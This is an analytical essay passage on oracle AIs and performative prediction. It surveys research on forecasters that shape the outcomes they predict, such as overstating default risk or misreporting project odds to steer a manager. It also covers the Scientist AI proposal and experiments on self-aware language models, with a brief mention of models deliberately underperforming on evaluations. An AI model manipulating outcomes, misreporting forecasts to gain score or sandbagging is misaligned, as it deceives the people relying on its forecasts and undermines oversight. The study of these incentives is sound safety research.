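In 2019, Steven Byrnes proposed leaving out the self-model instead. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a system that learns to fill in missing pieces of internet data. Its world model doesn't label anything as itself, its own actions or their consequences. It might learn from news stories that somebody is running an oracle on a supercomputer in Mexico without identifying that oracle as itself. To look for a cure for cancer, a user would ask it for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years, then try the treatment that scenario describes.

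Byrnes argues that such a system could not try to manipulate anyone, because it could not connect its outputs with people's reactions to them. He wants the system to lack even the list of available moves that the sliding-tile solver has.

The main objection in the replies to *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* is that nobody knows how to build such an oracle. A system can often predict events better if its model includes its own effect on them, so training for accuracy might produce a self-model that the designers never asked for. Byrnes conceded part of this. His example was an idealised computer that searches for the program that best predicts the internet, and he agreed that the program it finds might contain a representation of itself, even though the search may not.

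Another commenter pointed out that evolution has no self-model, yet produces things that are very good at preserving themselves. Byrnes replied that in evolution, DNA records what worked and shapes the next generation. His oracle would keep no such record of its own actions, so it would do something self-preserving only by chance. But a record could exist outside the oracle. If companies shut down some prediction projects and continue others, the surviving projects may be the ones whose forecasts happened to encourage people to continue them. This process would select for an effect on the world, even if no predictor represented that effect.

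### Two accurate forecasts with different scores

A few months later, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, published "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story in which people argue about how a machine that predicts almost everything will behave. An intern says that each of several different forecasts might come true if the machine made it, so the machine will somehow have to choose among them. A mathematician answers that training only moves the machine's forecasts towards what has already happened, so they might go round in circles forever. Demski didn't intend any of the characters to be completely right.

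John Maxwell's reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), considers a machine that models most things coarsely, and models itself in detail only if that improves its forecasts. His sequel, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, argues that even a coarse self-model could lead to self-fulfilling prophecies if the machine believes in "superpredictors". Suppose it has read that the forecasts of an oracle in Mexico usually come true. It then has good reason to forecast whatever it thinks the oracle will forecast. It could be right for this reason without realising that it is the oracle, much as Mach saw a shabby man on the omnibus without realising that he was looking at himself.

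The intern's problem is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a machine forecasts whether a concert will sell out. If it announces a chance below 0.7, people don't hurry and the actual chance is 0.5. If it announces 0.7 or more, they rush to buy tickets and the actual chance is 0.95. Announcing 0.5 or 0.95 would then be accurate. Now suppose the machine's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so that scores closer to zero are better. The expected scores are:

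announce 0.5: 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = -0.69

announce 0.95: 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 = -0.20

The forecast of 0.95 scores better because an almost certain event is easier to predict than one with an even chance of happening. With the newspaper and the bank, where 0.1 and 0.9 were both accurate, the two scores would be equal. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the general worry that rewarding an oracle for accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable.

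Whether a machine that announces 0.95 has a goal depends on why it announces that number. If it works out how each announcement would score and picks the one with the higher score, it is an agent, and selling out the concert is its means to a good score. If an empty hall were easier to predict, it would try to keep people away.

But suppose developers run a hundred versions of the machine and keep those with the best scores. They will keep the versions that announce 0.95, even though possibly none of them compared anything. The developers' selection responds to results, so by Kenton and colleagues' test the machine would count as an agent only together with the process that produced it. A third machine might have started with high forecasts and corrected them towards what happened.

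An experimenter could distinguish these machines by telling them that high forecasts now leave the chance of a sellout at 0.5, while low ones raise it to 0.95. A machine that compares scores would look for a new announcement at once. One that the developers had selected would change only after another round of selection. The third would announce 0.95, then lower its forecast after only half the concerts sold out. Nearly all of them would then sell out, and it would raise its forecast again.

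### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general mathematical framework for such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is "performative" if it changes the distribution of the outcomes it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default may charge her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for a forecast. A forecast is stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that this one produced. It is optimal if no other forecast would score better when each is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce. Even in a very simple case, a forecast can meet one standard but not the other. Suppose that if a bank announces a probability p of default, the actual probability is f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p, an instance of a formula they use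 for a biased coin. The score here is the average squared error, so lower is better.

| | Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable forecast | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Optimal forecast | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The optimal forecast overstates the risk of default. A bank that chose it would know that the actual probability was only 0.77, but the overstatement makes default more likely and therefore easier to predict, which slightly outweighs the penalty for being wrong.

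The two standards correspond closely to Price's Enquiry and Decision. Checking whether a forecast is stable means holding the outcomes fixed and asking which forecast fits them best. Finding the optimal forecast means comparing the outcomes that the possible forecasts would bring about, so someone who announces 0.83 on that basis is using the forecast to influence the outcome.

A bank that ignored its own influence could still reach the stable forecast by retraining, which means repeatedly replacing its forecast with one that fits the latest outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable forecast if outcomes don't respond too strongly to the forecast and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal forecasts are close together.

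*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable forecast, one that retraining leaves unchanged, can have the largest expected squared error of any forecast. Suppose that when a machine forecasts a probability p of default, the real probability becomes f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Retraining leads to a forecast of 0.5, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. Every other forecast has a smaller error, and the smallest is 0.2, for forecasts of 0 and 1. A machine that minimised this error would therefore forecast 0 or 1, even if it had calculated that the real probability would then be 0.2 or 0.8 respectively.

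People who use forecasts commercially usually want the forecast with the better score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, treats stability mainly as a substitute for optimality that is easier to find and check, though it also gives reasons to prefer stability. Someone who wants a machine to remain an observer should prefer stability for the more basic reason that the machine can reach a stable forecast without choosing outcomes.

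Stability still allows a great deal of influence. In the concert example, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.95 are both stable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find forecasts that shape outcomes but can't be distinguished from the true outcomes by any test in a given class of feasible tests. So a forecaster can have an excellent record and still have influenced the events it predicted.

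There may also be no stable forecast, as with the car park at the beach. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. Certain patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Retraining would alternate between forecasts of 90% and 20%, but a machine that maximised its score would predict exactly 70%. The patients would just miss the cutoff for extra care, and most would die. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps in outcomes are common in practice, because people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold.

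### What the training rewards

A scoring rule is "proper" if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. The logarithmic and squared-error scores are both proper. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues asked whether any proper scoring rule would still reward honesty if the forecast did affect the outcome.

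For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which only one forecast is self-consistent and another forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. If there are only two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly they respond, one can design a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as one likes, but this fails with three or more outcomes. Such rules also make accuracy matter enormously at some probabilities and hardly at all at others, which Oesterheld and colleagues compare to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2.

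In a simulation of 948 random ways in which a forecast could affect five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. The simulated worlds were very simple, so this only roughly indicates how large the errors might be elsewhere.

These results assume a forecaster that maximises its score. Whether training produces one depends on how it uses the outcomes, as the bank's loans illustrate:

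- If the training data are fixed, as with old loan records or text that people wrote before the model existed, no forecast made during training can change them. Training therefore can't reward any forecast for its influence.
- If the forecasts do affect outcomes, training can correct them in hindsight. At a forecast of 0.75, 75% of borrowers default. Given those defaults, 0.75 was the best forecast, so the machine stays there.
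- Training can also work by trial and error. The machine sometimes tries 0.8, gets an average error of 0.184 instead of 0.188, and shifts towards higher forecasts. It ends up near 0.83.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that when ordinary gradient training treats the observed outcome as fixed, it adjusts the model slightly towards forecasts that would have scored better on that outcome. Policy-gradient methods from reinforcement learning, which strengthen whatever scored well, also optimise the forecast's effect on the outcome. The same model and scoring rule can therefore produce a predictor that learns to influence outcomes or one that doesn't, depending on the training method.

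In *Partial Agency*, Demski calls short-sighted learning "partial agency" and reserves "full agency" for foresight. "Partial agency" seems too strong a term for a machine that only corrects its forecasts in hindsight, because it doesn't choose them based on what they will cause.

Hindsight training does not guarantee that a forecaster won't steer outcomes, and Hudson lists ways it still might. The forecaster might have learned to search among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might select the forecasters with the best records. A forecaster that learned from fixed data might behave differently once its forecasts affect outcomes. Developers might also abandon gradient training.

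One possible remedy is to ask what would happen under each action people might take, so that the forecaster no longer has to guess their reaction. Hudson points out that this creates a new incentive to misreport, using an example from Othman and Sandholm. A manager will choose whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the manager chooses the first project, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is -0.69. If it claims that the first project has only a 20% chance, the manager chooses the second, and the expected score improves to -0.56.

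Hudson proposes asking two forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. A forecaster then gains nothing by getting the manager to choose a more predictable project, because that makes the other forecaster's task easier too. Hudson proves that the manager chooses the best project whenever neither forecaster could gain by changing its report alone. In toy-environment experiments, training models this way also removed manipulative behaviour they had already learned. But like the counterfactual oracle, these forecasters are still score-maximisers, placed in a situation where manipulation doesn't raise their scores.

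### Keeping the loop open, or closing it

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative to building a score-maximiser. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions with explicit probabilities, but have no goals of its own. It could speed up research, check whether another AI's planned action is dangerous, and help people build more capable systems safely. To keep it from becoming an agent, they suggest training it with an objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, and asking it about counterfactual situations.

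The training objective would remove the reward for influence, as training on fixed data does. With counterfactual questions, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the machine wouldn't need to account for its own effects. With either measure, a very capable predictor might still learn to search for forecasts that serve some purpose, which is Hudson's first worry. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise warn that a model may optimise for something else on new questions, even if its training gave it the right incentives.

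Using a Scientist AI to check another system's plans would also make its forecasts very influential. If people block any plan with a forecast risk above 1%, the forecast determines whether the plan goes ahead, just as the hospital's forecast determines who gets extra care. This influence doesn't make the Scientist AI an agent, because a system can affect what people do without aiming to, as a smoke detector does when it empties a building. But people who rely on the Scientist AI need to know that it doesn't adjust its forecasts to get plans blocked or approved, and they can't establish this by checking its accuracy on the plans they allow.

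In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models already fit much of Friston's theory of active inference, but lack a tight loop between what they do and what they then perceive. They expect this loop to close, for example as models act through tools and learn from the results. They think this could give models more self-awareness and a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world.

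When a model's outputs affect its later inputs, the model can influence what it predicts. But this doesn't determine how it responds to an error. A forecaster that corrects itself in hindsight will change its forecast when the outcome differs from it. To have a drive to change the world, a predictor needs either predictions that persist despite errors, like the one that moves the elbow in Friston's theory, or training that rewards its influence.

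A pretrained model might get the persistence from the text it imitates. Suppose it predicts how a skilled programmer would continue a piece of work, and someone connects its output to a computer. It types a command, receives an error message, predicts what the programmer would type next, and so on until the program works. The model keeps predicting a programmer who wants a working program, because everything in the text suggests she does. The connected system may meet List and Pettit's conditions for acting on beliefs and goals even though the model was only predicting. It may also treat its own guesses as evidence of what the programmer knows, as in Ortega and colleagues' examples of self-delusion.

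Kulveit and colleagues are right that the loop matters, but it matters because the model is continuing text by people who pursue goals. If the same model were continuing a weather log, connecting it to the computer would only make the log longer.

### What language models know about themselves

If self-reference made an observer an agent, evidence that language models know things about themselves would be evidence of agency. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments on such self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models can judge fairly well how likely their own answers are to be right. Binder and colleagues found that a model can predict its own behaviour better than a different model can, even when the other model was trained on records of that behaviour.

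Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. A model trained on code with security flaws, for instance, could then output "The code I write is insecure", though nobody had trained it to produce such self-descriptions.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) investigated how small a change is enough for a model to describe its new behaviour. One rank-1 adapter was enough. Such an adapter leaves the model's original weights unchanged and adds to a grid of them a second grid built from two lists of numbers. For a 4,000-by-4,000 grid, this means training 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Adding a single fixed vector to the model's internal activity also reproduced the full behavioural effect. The internal representations differed between kinds of behaviour, so the models did not seem to rely on one general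 representation of themselves.

A simple explanation for Binder and colleagues' result could be that a model asked what it would say in some situation partly runs the process that would produce the answer, just as the chess program could predict its opening move by running a copy of itself. Another model would have to infer the first model's answer from examples. The first model therefore has a real advantage in knowledge, but an IGNUS might have the same kind of advantage over a bystander.

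The report about insecure code is also like an entry on the detective's list. A model could report that it writes insecure code and go on writing it, with no tendency to fix the code or to keep it insecure. The experiments would be evidence about agency if they showed a model using what it knew about itself to bring something about. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* mentions the possibility that models might use self-knowledge to underperform deliberately on evaluations. An experimenter could test for this by changing the consequences of a low score and checking whether the model's performance changed. The self-reports alone show only that the model has information it could use.

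### Whether a language model is an agent

*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that language models are not autonomous agents, whatever they know about themselves, and calls them libraries that talk. The paper applies three conditions for agency that Barandiaran had earlier set out with Di Paolo and Rohde. A language model lacks individuality because it doesn't produce or maintain itself. It doesn't generate its own norms, because people choose what it trains on and what counts as success. It meets the third condition, being the lasting source of its interactions, at most in part, because it normally waits for someone to type something.

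These points are largely correct about a chatbot with fixed weights. A conversation leaves the weights unchanged, so a bad answer has no effect on the model that gave it. The points are less true of a system that uses tools to work on a task for hours, because it starts many interactions itself and its notes from the first hour affect what it does in the second. Even so, people maintain the computers it runs on, and nothing it does keeps it in existence the way swimming towards food keeps a bacterium alive.

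Someone who accepts List and Pettit's account can grant all this and deny that it settles whether the system is an agent. Their bottle robot doesn't maintain itself, and its builders gave it its goal, but it still picks movements that will put bottles upright. A system trained by reinforcement to complete tasks may likewise compare possible steps and take the one it predicts will work. It would then be an agent in the thick sense without being autonomous in Barandiaran and Almendros's sense. There is less reason to call a pretrained model that only continues text an agent, because it may produce each word without comparing the results of different words.

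Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the robot and the trained system only carry out other people's purposes. This matters for whether anything can go well or badly for the system itself, but much less for predicting whether a forecaster will push a patient's forecast down to 70%. A forecaster that chooses its output to improve its score will make that change regardless of where that goal came from.
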